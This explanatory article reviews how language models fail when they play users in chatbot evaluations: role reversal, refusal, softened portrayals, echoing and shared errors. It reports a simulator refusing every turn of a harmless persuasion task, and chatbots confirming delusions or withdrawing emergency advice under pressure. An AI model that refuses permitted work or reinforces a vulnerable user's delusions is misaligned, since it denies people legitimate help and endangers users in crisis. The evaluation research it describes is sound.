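# Failure modes of the simulator model when language models play users

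## How a language model is set up to play the user

A user simulator is a language model that writes the human side of a test conversation. Companies and researchers use one to test how a chatbot or software agent behaves over many exchanges when they cannot, or prefer not to, use human testers. The system under test is the target model. The simulator plays a user based on a written description, called the persona, and a judge (another model or a person) scores the finished conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction among the uses. The weakness of this setup is that the result depends on both the simulator and the target, but most evaluations examine only the target.

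### Why evaluators simulate users

Some chatbot faults appear only after several exchanges, so a test that stops at the first answer misses them. In an example from *SIM-UT* (2026), an evaluation of medical triage chatbots, a chatbot correctly tells a user that the symptoms are an emergency. It then withdraws this advice when the user plays the symptoms down without adding any new medical fact.

In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities such as depression or mania, and scored every turn. The chatbots' concerning behaviour tended to increase as the conversations went on, fastest with the manic and psychotic users. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) similarly says that a request that looks ordinary on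 its own can mean something else after earlier signs of distress.

Developers can test long conversations without a live simulator. For its GPT-5.1 system card of November 2025, OpenAI used very long conversations in which past models had already behaved badly, and had the new model continue from there. This method is repeatable and avoids simulator errors, but the user's lines are fixed and respond to an older model. Because the test starts after the conversation has gone wrong, it can measure whether the target recovers but not whether it would have behaved badly in the first place.

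Having people play the user instead would be slow. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of customer-service agents, participants were expected to need 35 to 40 minutes for four short retail tasks. At that pace, the 810 mental-health conversations would take about 120 to 135 hours of typing, and someone would have to pay for those hours again with every new model version. Comparisons would also be hard to repeat, because a person never has the same conversation twice. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) cites both the cost and the difficulty of repeating a comparison.

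Distressing scenarios can also harm human testers. Red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to draw harmful output from a model, often means speaking for hours as someone suicidal or violent. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among people who do this work. It argues that playing a role carries risks beyond those of reading disturbing material. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares that exposure to what content moderators and emergency responders face. The harm isn't universal (testers in one Anthropic study felt positively about their tasks), and most of the evidence comes from interviews and press accounts. Testing an unproven chatbot on people in an actual crisis could also put them at risk, and *PatientHub* (2026), a software framework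 for simulated patients, lists avoiding that risk among the main advantages of simulation.

### One conversation, step by step

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) is a good worked example because it includes the full set-up. It tests whether chatbots still respond safely to a distressed user when the user expresses that distress through a delusion.

A language model created 30 personas by recombining features of 40 published cases of people whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced. Each persona has a background, vulnerabilities, a delusional theme and a list of symptoms for each stage of distress. The persona goes into the simulator's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt also includes rules of conduct: "Stay fully in character; your output is only what that person would type." Messages should be two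 to four short sentences long and reveal details gradually. The user may resist or deflect the chatbot's offers of help.

A chat model takes a transcript in which every message is labeled "user" or "assistant", and it is trained to write the next "assistant" message. To make the simulator write user messages, the test software swaps the labels in its transcript, marking the target's replies as "user" and the simulator's own earlier messages as "assistant". The simulator then writes the next message under the "assistant" label, and the software passes that message, but not the persona, to the target as an ordinary user message.

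The target replies, the software swaps the labels again, and the loop continues. Each conversation in this study ran for 16 turns, and the simulator's instructions changed as it progressed. On the balanced schedule, the user had four turns with no distress, four with mild distress, four with moderate distress, and four in which thoughts of harm began to appear.

A fixed length is the simplest stopping rule. Weilnhammer and colleagues capped conversations at ten turns but let the simulator end one sooner if it judged the audit complete. *SIM-UT* also allowed ten turns, with an early end if the chatbot handed over to a clinician or the simulated user had no more questions. Under rules like these, the simulator partly controls how long the target stays under pressure, which matters a lot if faults appear late in the conversation.

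Finally, the judge scores the transcript. Aquilina and colleagues used a language model to rate whether each reply confirmed the delusion, whether it enabled harm, and whether it pointed the user towards help. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of retail and airline customer service, a program does most of the scoring by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. Neither kind of judge assesses whether the simulator played its part, so that needs a separate check. Aquilina and colleagues had two clinically trained raters label a sample of the user messages. The labels matched the intended level of distress well (a weighted kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) and the intended presence of delusion less well (0.57).

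### The notation

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, a paper on training simulators, write the loop in two expressions. Let $c$ be the task context, meaning the persona, the goal and any other instructions to the simulator. Let $H_t$ be the conversation up to and including the user's turn $x_t$, and let $y_t$ be the target's reply to it. Then

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim u(\cdot \mid c, H_t, y_t)$$

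where $\pi$ is the target, $u$ is the simulator, and the sign $\sim$ means that the model samples what stands on the left from the probability distribution on the right. In some designs $c$ changes from turn to turn. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), for instance, gives its simulator a fresh rhetorical aim at every turn so that the user escalates by degrees.

Note that $c$ appears only in the simulator's half. Whatever the target learns about the user, it learns from what the simulator discloses. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole conversation of $T$ exchanges:

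$$P(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_T, y_T \mid c) = u(x_1 \mid c)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid H_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} u(x_{t+1} \mid c, H_t, y_t)$$

The reported result averages the judge's scores over conversations sampled this way, so it depends on $u$ as much as on $\pi$. If the simulator almost never writes an angry turn, the target almost never meets an angry user, and running ten times as many conversations barely helps. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) describes a simulator that gives up its assigned goal before trying the remaining options, and so never steers the conversation to the edge cases under test. The simulator also affects training, because it determines which user behaviours an assistant learns from, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out.

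Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulator. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers could not tell how much of the gap came from Sonnet 4.5 being a more capable simulator and how much from its having seen the benchmark in training.

### A helpful assistant in the wrong chair

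Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it by people. The resulting base model can continue a complaint as readily as an apology. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, then rewarding replies that people or other models rate as helpful and safe. The assistant's replies are thorough, polite and clear, and it tends to avoid producing anything dangerous.

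To play a user convincingly, a model has to do nearly the opposite of what an assistant does. People type as little as they can, leave out the order number, change their minds, insist on things that aren't true, and give up. A person in crisis may say alarming things and refuse help. Post-training discourages most of this behaviour, and a few lines describing a persona have to override that training. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants made worse simulators. They describe base models as neutral material that developers can train towards either role.

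But using a raw base model instead doesn't solve the problem. Phan and colleagues tested one fixed agent on τ-bench with different users. Real people got their task done in 63.6% of conversations, and the rate was about 15 and 16 points lower with two base models playing the user. This is why there is interest in models trained specifically to write user turns.

### Four ways the simulator fails

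The crudest failure is a character break, meaning any turn in which the simulator stops speaking as the assigned user. For example, a simulator might play a user who wants to double his dose of blood-pressure tablets after one bad reading. The target asks what dose he takes now, and the simulator writes, "Before changing a dose it's important to speak to a pharmacist. Would you like some questions to ask them?" In this role reversal, the simulator acts as a second assistant and gives the warning that the target was supposed to give. A judge may then credit the target with a safe conversation, or the target may omit the warning because it has already been given and be marked down.

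When Aquilina and colleagues were choosing a simulator, the closed models they tried often broke character after a harmful reply, flagging the content instead of carrying on as the user. This was one reason they picked an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. If breaks tend to follow harmful replies, they spoil the most conversations with the targets that give harmful replies most often. An evaluator who throws out these void conversations (ones that nobody can score as intended, because the simulator failed) will make those targets look safer than they are.

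Refusal and softening are about what the simulator is willing to portray. A simulator might be asked to play a woman with bipolar disorder who has stopped her medication, hasn't slept for four nights, feels wonderful and has no intention of telling her doctor. The target asks how she is. A simulator that refuses writes "I can't play someone in a mental-health crisis", and anyone reading the transcript will notice. A simulator that softens writes "Not sleeping great and I skipped a few pills, I should probably ring my doctor, right?" The target agrees and passes without having faced the user the test called for. Softening can also lower a target's score. If the judge gives credit for directing the user to professional help, a sensible reply to a mildly tired user scores zero, because the target had little reason to suggest it.

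A simulator can also stay in role but write like an assistant. Suppose the persona is an irritated customer who has a broken lamp and no idea where the receipt is. A person might type "lamp broke, want my money back". The simulator opens with "Hello! I'd like to return the desk lamp from order 48213, delivered on 3 May, for a refund to my original card." When the agent looks up the wrong order, the simulator answers "No problem, thank you for checking!" and patiently repeats the details. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) shows similar behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, which follows the task accurately but writes more polished and exhaustive messages than real users do.

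Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, call this tendency to cooperate and pursue the goal "assistant bias". They stress that real users often leave before reaching their goal, whereas simulators keep going until the agent succeeds. The agent then gets credit for conversations that a person would have abandoned. In the comparison by Phan and colleagues, the agent that scored 63.6% with people scored between 82.4% and 84.4% with three leading commercial models as users.

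Simulation can underestimate an agent's success rate as well as overestimate it. Seshadri and colleagues selected retail tasks on which the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, and found that it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. Some of that difference may be luck, since there were only three such tasks and five runs is a small sample for judging a task impossible. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

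In the fourth failure, the simulator makes the same mistake as the target, and the style of the conversation doesn't reveal it. For example, a simulator playing a shopkeeper asks for the average price per kilo across a month of orders. The target takes the plain average of the listed prices and ignores how much was bought at each price. The simulator makes the same error, so it replies "Perfect, exactly what I needed." A real shopkeeper might have seen that the figure was off. Shared mistakes are a natural worry if the simulator and the target come from the same developer's line of models. They usually make the target look better, but they can also make it look worse. This happens when the simulator misreads its own instructions and asks for the wrong thing, the target reads the request the same way and doesn't question it, and the database check records a failure.

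Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 both as their main simulator and as one of the nine targets, and it received the lowest score for concerning behaviour. It may well have been the safest of the nine, but the ranking alone can't separate that from an advantage in facing a copy of itself. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the results are right either, because two copies of a model can share a misconception and still give consistent results. In the τ-bench comparison, results varied least when GPT-4o played both the user and the agent, which Seshadri and colleagues tentatively attribute to the closer match between the two models.

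Ordinary quality checks may not detect a simulated user that favours one agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* reports a test in which researchers deliberately made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three evaluation suites they tried detected it.

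## Testing whether the simulator stays in the user's role

Some character breaks are obvious in a transcript, such as a simulator announcing that it is an AI. Others are noticeable only when the evaluator compares the transcript with the persona. For example, a simulator that swaps its assigned request for an easier one still sounds like a customer. No single test catches both kinds, so it helps to sort the breaks before testing for them.

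### Six kinds of break

Suppose the persona is a hotel guest who wants to cancel a booking and get a refund to her card, and the target is the hotel's booking assistant. These invented turns show how the simulator could go wrong.

| Kind of break | What the simulator does | Sample turn |
|---|---|---|
| Role reversal | Does the assistant's job | "Have you checked the cancellation deadline? That should tell you if a refund is possible." |
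| Claiming to be the service agent | Speaks for the company | "Thanks for your patience. I've cancelled your booking and issued the refund." |
| Echoing | Gradually takes on the partner's tone and aims | "Of course! I'm here if you need anything else." |
| Commenting on the exercise | Steps outside the conversation | "As the simulated guest, I would now become more frustrated." |
| Losing the goal | Speaks as a user who wants something else | "Hi, can I move my booking to May?" |
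| Accepting a diversion | Follows the target's suggestion away from the goal | "Sure, show me the spa packages instead." |

Role reversal, posing as the agent and echoing overlap a lot, and a single turn can show all three. A simulated guest who loses her goal or accepts a diversion is still speaking as a user, but not as the user the persona describes.

A simulator can lose track of the user's goal entirely. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) includes a retail conversation in which the simulated customer opens with "I am going to act like I'm in front of a linux terminal now". When the agent declines and asks for an email address, the customer requests a biography of a figure skater called "NAME_1". The name looks like a placeholder from an anonymised chat log, so the simulator was probably reproducing its training data. No agent could have completed the assigned task in this conversation,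 but a database check would still record a failure.

### Provoking a break in one turn

It takes many conversations to see the simulator break role by chance. Naous and colleagues instead provoke breaks with two tests that each need only one new user turn.

The first test measures role adherence. The user opens with a multiple-choice question from CommonsenseQA, a dataset of everyday-knowledge questions. One example asks for the nickname of the monster that the beauty loved, with the choices beast, ugly, ugliness and satellite. GPT-4o then writes an assistant reply that admits to not knowing and asks the user for the answer. The simulator writes the next user turn and fails if that turn contains one or two of the choices. Naous and colleagues ran the test on 2,000 questions and ignored turns that list every choice, because they found that these simply repeated the question.

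The second test measures intent adherence, or whether the simulated user sticks to the original request. The user asks an open question from another dataset, NaturalQuestions, such as who sang "I'm a Nut". GPT-4o replies that it isn't sure and offers something else, for example a look at unusual musical instruments. GPT-4o then judges the simulator's next turn, which passes if it declines the offer and keeps to the question. This test also used 2,000 questions.

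| Simulator | Type | Kept the user role (%) | Kept the original intent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Prompted assistant | 77.55 | 54.95 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Prompted assistant | 63.25 | 78.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted assistant | 80.20 | 88.70 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted assistant | 38.85 | 70.95 |
| USP-8b | Trained on user turns | 98.05 | 97.55 |
| UserLM-1b | Trained on user turns | 91.30 | 93.55 |
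| UserLM-8b | Trained on user turns | 93.95 | 94.65 |

GPT-4o answered its own question in about 61% of cases, and it did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini on both tests. With 2,000 questions, sampling error is about one percentage point, so chance doesn't explain these gaps. UserLM-8b, which was trained on the human side of real conversations, did far better, although the older USP-8b beat it on both tests.

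It's less clear what a good score would be, because neither test has a human reference value. Naous and colleagues give human figures for some of their other measures, such as the variety of opening messages, but not for these two. A real person asked "Could you just tell me the answer instead?" might well type "beast i guess", which would count as a failure. Real users also sometimes take up suggestions, so a simulator that scores 100% could give in less often than people do. An evaluator who relies on these tests should put a few hundred of the same assistant replies to human participants and aim to match their score.

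The scoring rule for role adherence also misjudges some replies, because it checks only whether the simulator gives the answer away, which is just one symptom of role reversal. The out-of-role reply "I'm an AI, so I can't know that" passes because it names none of the choices, while the in-role reply "no idea, beast? that's why I'm asking you" fails because it names one.

The prompted models in the table are also old by now. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on a user-simulation task from Naous and colleagues. GPT-5.4 scored 0.575, GPT-5-nano scored 0.324, and DITTO, an 8-billion-parameter model that the team trained on tasks of this kind, scored 0.930. Each figure is a single overall score, so it can't be compared with GPT-4o's 38.85%. The results do suggest that newer general-purpose models still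 trail specially trained ones by a wide margin.

Simulators trained on user turns can still break character. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* lists switching from user to assistant mid-message as one of three common errors in these models. Its quality check gives a conversation zero if the simulator switches roles this way or copies its instructions or an earlier turn word for word. The check is a useful filter, but the combined score doesn't separate role switches from copying.

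### Tracking whether the user still wants the same thing

Goal loss needs a test that follows the whole conversation. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, began by reading about 50 conversations in which two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, played the user. They sorted the failures into five patterns:

- **Confusion (33%).** The simulator mixes up parts of its goal. Told to return one item and exchange another, it asks to return both.
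- **Contradiction (23%).** It goes against a stated fact, for instance by inventing card details for a user who doesn't have them.
- **Wrongful termination (21%).** It leaves before the agent has replied, or carries on until the turn limit.
- **Poor length management (12%).** It runs out of turns before raising everything on its list.
- **Misprioritization (11%).** It gets stuck on one impossible request, or leaves after completing only one of several.

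The percentages add up to 100, so they show each type's share of the failures, not how often simulators fail. Several of these patterns unfairly penalise the agent. In one wrongful termination from *CUEing User Simulators*, the simulated customer approved a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the change.

To detect such failures automatically, Mehri and colleagues keep a running record called the user goal state. A language model splits the written goal into small parts of five types: facts about the user, rules of behavior ("you are a private person and reveal little about yourself"), tasks, requirements attached to the tasks, and preferences. Facts and rules start with the status "aligned", and a single violation permanently changes it to "misaligned". Preferences start as "misaligned" and become "aligned" once the user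 has voiced them. Tasks and requirements start as "incomplete" and can move to "attempted" and then "complete".

After every exchange, a judge model (Qwen 2.5 72B) reads the conversation and updates the status of each part separately. The score is the share of parts that end in a good status. "Attempted" counts as good, so the simulator doesn't lose points when the agent or the booking system prevents success.

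The researchers ran this test on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and on a harder set of 150 goals of their own. Prompted models averaged between 61.3% and 90.6%, but scores differed widely between types. On the retail tasks, Llama 3.3 70B attempted or completed 99.6% of its tasks but kept only 46.1% of its behavioral rules. A check on task completion would have missed this failure to stay in the user's role.

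The strict scoring explains part of that low figure. A simulator that obeys a rule in 95% of its turns has about a 60% chance of getting through ten turns without a violation. The judge was also least reliable on these rules, matching human annotators' labels 72.7% of the time, compared with 85.7% overall.

The same record can help the simulator stay on course. In the notation of the first section, Mehri and colleagues add the latest goal state $S_t$ to the simulator's instructions at every turn:

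$$x_{t+1} \sim u(\cdot \mid c, H_t, y_t, S_t)$$

On the airline tasks, adding the goal state raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 81.8% to 87.2%, and its score on behavioral rules from 41.0% to 57.4%. Repeating the goal at each turn without the progress record also helped, but generally less. But adding the goal state lowered Gemma 3 27B's average on the harder set from 83.0% to 73.9%, so the method isn't safe to adopt without testing. Training small models on conversations produced with the goal state, and then rewarding them for staying aligned, gave larger gains of up to 14.1 points.

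How well a simulator keeps its goal also depends on how the assistant replies. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* ran one simulator against assistants that differed only in how they answered. The simulator completed 62.8% of its workflows correctly with an assistant that reported only success or failure, and 92.8% with one that restated what it had just tried. In one workflow, the user had to try up to five car models when booking a taxi. The simulator gave up after three and moved on to the restaurant when the assistant was terse, but it tried the fourth model, which was available, when the assistant restated each attempt.

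A talkative target can outscore a terse one just because its replies remind the simulator of what has already been tried, which is a serious problem for comparisons. Once the simulator kept its own history of attempts, the target's reply style made little difference. Evaluators should therefore test the simulator with several reply styles before ranking targets.

### Echoing in long conversations

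Echoing tends to appear late in a conversation, so a test with one provoked turn can easily miss it. In *Echoing*, a Salesforce study, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) define it as an agent abandoning its assigned identity and mirroring its partner, a definition that includes role reversal and posing as the service agent. They had 22 model configurations play customers buying cars, booking hotels or purchasing supplies from seller agents, in more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o judged whether either side had left its role, and it agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of a sample of 150.

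Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model, and the model playing the customer was more likely to slip out of its role than the one playing the other side. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 17% in supply purchasing to 58% in car sales, so a simulator that passes in one domain may fail in another. Letting models reason before replying lowered the rate only slightly, from 37.7% to 32.8%, and more reasoning effort made no difference.

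The first slip out of role came at turn 7.6 on average. Many simulated-user tests stop at around ten turns, so a short pilot could miss slips that appear in the last third of the full test. Task success doesn't reveal these slips either. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only among those. In one case, a customer agent started proposing packages as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel agent accepted.

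These customers were negotiating agents with their own budgets and tools, not simulators in a chatbot test, so the rates don't apply directly to simulators. The same researchers found much less echoing in simulated medical consultations, which they tentatively attribute to the clearer hierarchy between doctor and patient.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, study a setup closer to user simulation, in which a "client" with a detailed persona, such as a stressed person seeking financial advice, talks to a "responder". In their example, the responder suggests starting with the basics, and the client replies, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Ten turns later, the client tells the responder, "I'm here for you."

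Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations that used an ordinary conversation history, depending on the pair of models. GPT-4o-mini was the worst client, at 57% to 82%, even though it did best among the prompted assistants on the role-adherence test of Naous and colleagues. The two set-ups differ in many ways, but a good score on one provoked turn doesn't guarantee that a model will stay in the user's role for twenty turns. The responder in *SPASM* was prompted to chat like a human peer and not to give structured advice, so a client facing a normal assistant might echo more or less often.

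Luo and Laban also measure persona drift, a slower change in which the simulator stays a user but becomes a different one. Before the conversation they ask the simulator three questions: what principles guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. They repeat the questions at intervals in a separate call, so the conversation itself isn't affected. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drift at turn $t$ is

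$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\big(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\big)$$

where $A^{(0)}$ is the first answer, $A^{(t)}$ the later one and $E$ the embedding. Identical answers give zero. The probe is cheap to run, but it tests how the simulator describes itself and not how it behaves. A simulator could give perfectly stable answers about coping with stress and still hand out budgeting tips.

### Keeping the simulator in role

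The simplest remedy is to instruct the simulator to stay in the user's role. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) uses a typical instruction, which forbids the simulator to break character, add commentary, admit to being an AI or mention its instructions. This directly addresses comments on the exercise, but it doesn't cover what the simulator should do when the target asks it for help.

*ISE* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for generating training conversations with computer-using agents, has a more specific rule called the perspective lock. The simulator must remain a provider of information and never become a requester, which means it tells the agent what it needs and doesn't ask what the agent needs. Under three further rules, the simulator must also match the persona's level of expertise, raise one request at a time, and react to what actually happened, as shown in the agent's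 last reply.

Luo and colleagues searched 202,997 user turns for 23 phrases typical of assistants, such as "I'd be happy to", and found them in only 40 turns, or 0.02%. However, they didn't run the simulator without the lock, so the result doesn't show how much the lock contributed. They had also already discarded conversations that never reached completion, which may have included some of the worst breaks from the user's role. The search could also miss assistant-like turns that contain none of the 23 phrases, such as "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

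Shekkizhar and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of instructions. They compared three prompts of increasing detail. The most explicit one told the model playing the customer that it represented only the customer's interests and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue. This prompt modestly helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in at least 64% of conversations with each of the three prompts.

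Another approach changes the speaker labels in the conversation history. Luo and Laban store each message under its speaker's name. Before every call, they relabel the history so that the model's own messages are marked "self" and the other side's "partner", without changing the wording or order. With this change, human annotators found no echoing in any of the nine model pairs. Persona drift also fell in most comparisons, though DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about motivation showed no reliable change.

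That is the strongest result for any of these remedies, but a language model judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabeled conversations, and the paper is inconsistent about whether people read all of them or only the flagged ones. If they read only the flagged ones, they could have missed some echoes. Luo and Laban suspect that confusion arises when both models see a shared transcript whose role labels don't fit their own point of view. Test software that already swaps the "user" and "assistant" labels for the simulator, as described in the first section, has fixed part of this problem and may gain less. Checking that the swap works takes almost no effort, so it's a sensible first step when a simulator keeps answering its own questions.

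The last group of remedies checks the role at every turn. Shekkizhar and colleagues required each agent to fill in two fields, one for its role and one for its message, and passed only the message to the other side. Echoing fell to 9% across the GPT and Claude Sonnet models they tested this way. They left out Gemini 2.5, which had some of the highest rates, so the 9% isn't comparable with the 70% maximum. They also tried reminding agents of their identity every few turns, but this made the conversations disordered.

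A second model can do the checking instead. In *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a framework for testing whether chatbots stick to their assigned roles, a monitor reviews each simulated user turn before the target sees it, and it revised 16% of them. Human annotators rated how well the turns kept to the user's role in a sample of 80 conversations and found 95.3% acceptable. Without ratings of the original turns, it's hard to tell how much the monitor contributed to that result, and some revisions may not have fixed a break in character. Evaluators who use a monitor should save the original turns and count revisions separately for each target. If the simulator needs far more correction with one target than with another, the two targets are no longer being tested with the same user.

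## Finding refusals and softened portrayals of vulnerable users

A simulator that plays an ordinary customer well may still fail when the persona is suicidal or delusional. It may refuse before the conversation starts, leave the role partway through, or play a milder user than the persona describes.

### Why safety training causes all three

When a man tells a chatbot he is thinking about suicide, the developer wants the chatbot to respond seriously, point him towards help and write nothing that deepens his despair. A simulator playing that man has to write his messages. A model with good safety training may treat this as a request for disturbing text and decline.

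A simulator that accepts the role still has to respond to the target's replies as the user would. Suppose the target tells a user that God has chosen him and that he no longer needs his medication. If the simulator objects, as an assistant should, it has left its role. Softened portrayals probably come from the same training that leads a model to object. A model that has learned to write the safest acceptable version of a text will tend to do the same when it portrays a suicidal user.

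In the delusion study by Aquilina and colleagues, 11 of the 30 personas believe that the chatbot they are talking to is conscious or godlike. Developers often train chatbots to correct this belief, and the simulator is itself a chatbot, so its instructions forbid it to correct anything the target says about itself.

Softening is the hardest of the three to detect because people in distress often play down their problems, and a softened user sounds just like them. A new prompt may turn refusals into softening, so a drop in refusals doesn't prove that the simulator has improved.

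Simulators also soften users outside mental health. Phan and colleagues compare simulated retail conversations with a real person's. The persona is a private man who shares information only when he has to, and he wants to swap a desk lamp. The human participant typed "Why do you need my name and ZIP code?" and gave them in the next message. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave both at the first request. Either transcript would pass as an ordinary customer's, but neither shows the reluctance being tested. The larger of the team's own trained simulators was too guarded. It kept refusing to identify itself and finally asked for a transfer, which shows that making a simulated user more difficult doesn't necessarily make it more faithful.

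### When refusals look like results

Test software can hide refusals that should otherwise be easy to count. Phan and colleagues tested five versions of an agent with nine models playing the user. In PersuadeGym, one of the eight test environments, the agent tries to change the user's mind about a statement. The simulator returns a reply and its current stance, on a seven-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the agent's reward depends on how far that stance moves.

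When Claude Opus 5 played the user, all 672 turns contained no text, only a status code marking a refusal. The software replaced each missing reply with a fixed line, "I'm having trouble understanding your argument right now," left the user's stance unchanged, and gave the agent zero reward. All five agents therefore scored 0.00, whatever they had argued. With GPT-5.6 as the user, the same agents scored between 45.24 and 68.65.

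The subject was hardly sensitive. The statement in the published example was that anti-ageing therapies should be available even if they are expensive. Claude Sonnet 5 received the same input and answered that it partly agreed. The researchers resent five of the failed requests separately and Opus 5 refused all five, so a temporary technical fault is unlikely.

They don't establish a cause, though. The refusal may have come from the model itself or from a separate filter in the service that runs it, since either could produce an empty reply. The persuasion set-up or the required output format could have triggered it. Finding out would require comparing requests that differ in only one respect, and the paper reports no such comparison. The case doesn't show that Opus 5 refuses to play users in general, because the agents earned normal scores with it as the user in the other seven environments.

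Phan and colleagues caught this failure because it was total, and they marked the zeros in their results as simulator failures. A partial failure would be much harder to notice. If the simulator refused in one conversation out of ten, an agent that would otherwise score 60 would get 54, and nobody would have reason to question it. With Kimi K3 as the user, the agents scored only 8.73 to 13.10 on the same task. That may well reflect a stubborn user, but we can't rule out from the scores alone that some turns failed.

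The software should save every refusal code and empty reply. When either occurs, it should end the conversation and label it void instead of inventing a user turn. The evaluator can then count the void conversations for each persona and each target, and should report those counts next to the scores, because discarding void conversations without reporting them can also bias the result.

### Breaks that follow a harmful reply

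Aquilina and colleagues rejected closed models as simulators partly because of mid-conversation breaks. They give no rate of breaks for any of those models, so the size of the problem is unknown.

Before the main test, an evaluator can measure whether harmful replies make the simulator leave its role more often than safe ones. The evaluator takes one conversation up to a critical point and writes two versions of the target's next reply, one safe and one that endorses the delusion. The simulator then receives each version many times, and the evaluator counts how often it leaves the role. If it does so after 2% of the safe replies and 30% of the harmful ones, it will cut short the conversations that matter most. A plain average over all turns would hide this difference, especially if most targets behave well.

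### Checking whether the distress comes through

Detecting softening requires comparing what the user says with what the persona called for. The main finding of Aquilina and colleagues depends on this check. They ran 4,200 conversations with six target models: OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.3-70B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Each persona had two versions. In one the user was distressed, and in the other he expressed the same distress as part of a delusion. Three schedules varied how quickly the distress rose, but each ended with four turns in which the user hinted at harming himself or others.

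The weaker targets directed users to help much less often when the users were delusional. On the balanced schedule, OLMo-3-7B did so in 37.2% of its replies during those last four turns when the user was only distressed, and in 8.3% when the user was also delusional. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did not show this drop. But if the simulator had softened the delusional users more than the others, OLMo would have had less reason to direct them to help, and the simulator would have caused part of the gap.

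The study's two clinical raters marked each message in their sample as showing no distress, mild distress, moderate distress, or moderate distress with a hint of harm. They also marked whether it contained beliefs that seemed disconnected from reality. They saw the persona's background but not the rest of the conversation. The weighted kappa was 0.81 for distress, and the kappa was 0.57 for delusion.

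Weighted kappa counts a near miss as a smaller error than a wide one. Its formula is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the share of messages with intended level $i$ and rated level $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share that chance would produce, and the penalty $w_{ij}$ grows with the distance between the two levels.

A high weighted kappa can hide the failure that matters here. Suppose a simulator writes 100 messages, 25 at each of four levels. Raters confirm the intended level of every message except the 25 meant to hint at harm, which they all rate as moderate distress. The simulator is useless for the test because it never expresses a thought of self-harm. Its weighted kappa is still 0.78 if the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between the intended and rated levels, and 0.88 if it grows with the square of that distance.

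That probably didn't happen in this study. In the distress-only conversations, the open models offered help far more often once the final phase began, so something in the user's messages must have changed. When the researchers asked the targets to assess the user's distress before replying, the targets also chose the highest available level for at least 88% of the final turns in both versions. But that level covered both moderate distress and thoughts of self-harm, so these ratings can't show whether the simulator expressed the latter. Anyone who reports a kappa for simulated distress should include a table of intended against rated levels, which would show this directly.

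The figure for delusion may be lower because the simulator left the delusion out of some messages, or because the delusion was there but didn't show when a message was read on its own. For example, a user who ignores a friend's call to keep talking to the chatbot sounds lonely, and only the surrounding turns reveal that he thinks he and the chatbot are in a relationship. If the simulator did leave the delusion out, the two versions were more alike than intended, which would tend to make the reported gap too small.

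Ratings of single messages miss softening in how the user reacts to the target. A simulated user can sound desperate in every message and still thank the target for the first helpline number it offers. To catch this, raters have to read whole conversations and note how the user responds to each offer of help. The study's raters also compared the messages with its own levels of distress, not with what people in crisis actually type. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that their messages remain more stylised than real chat logs.

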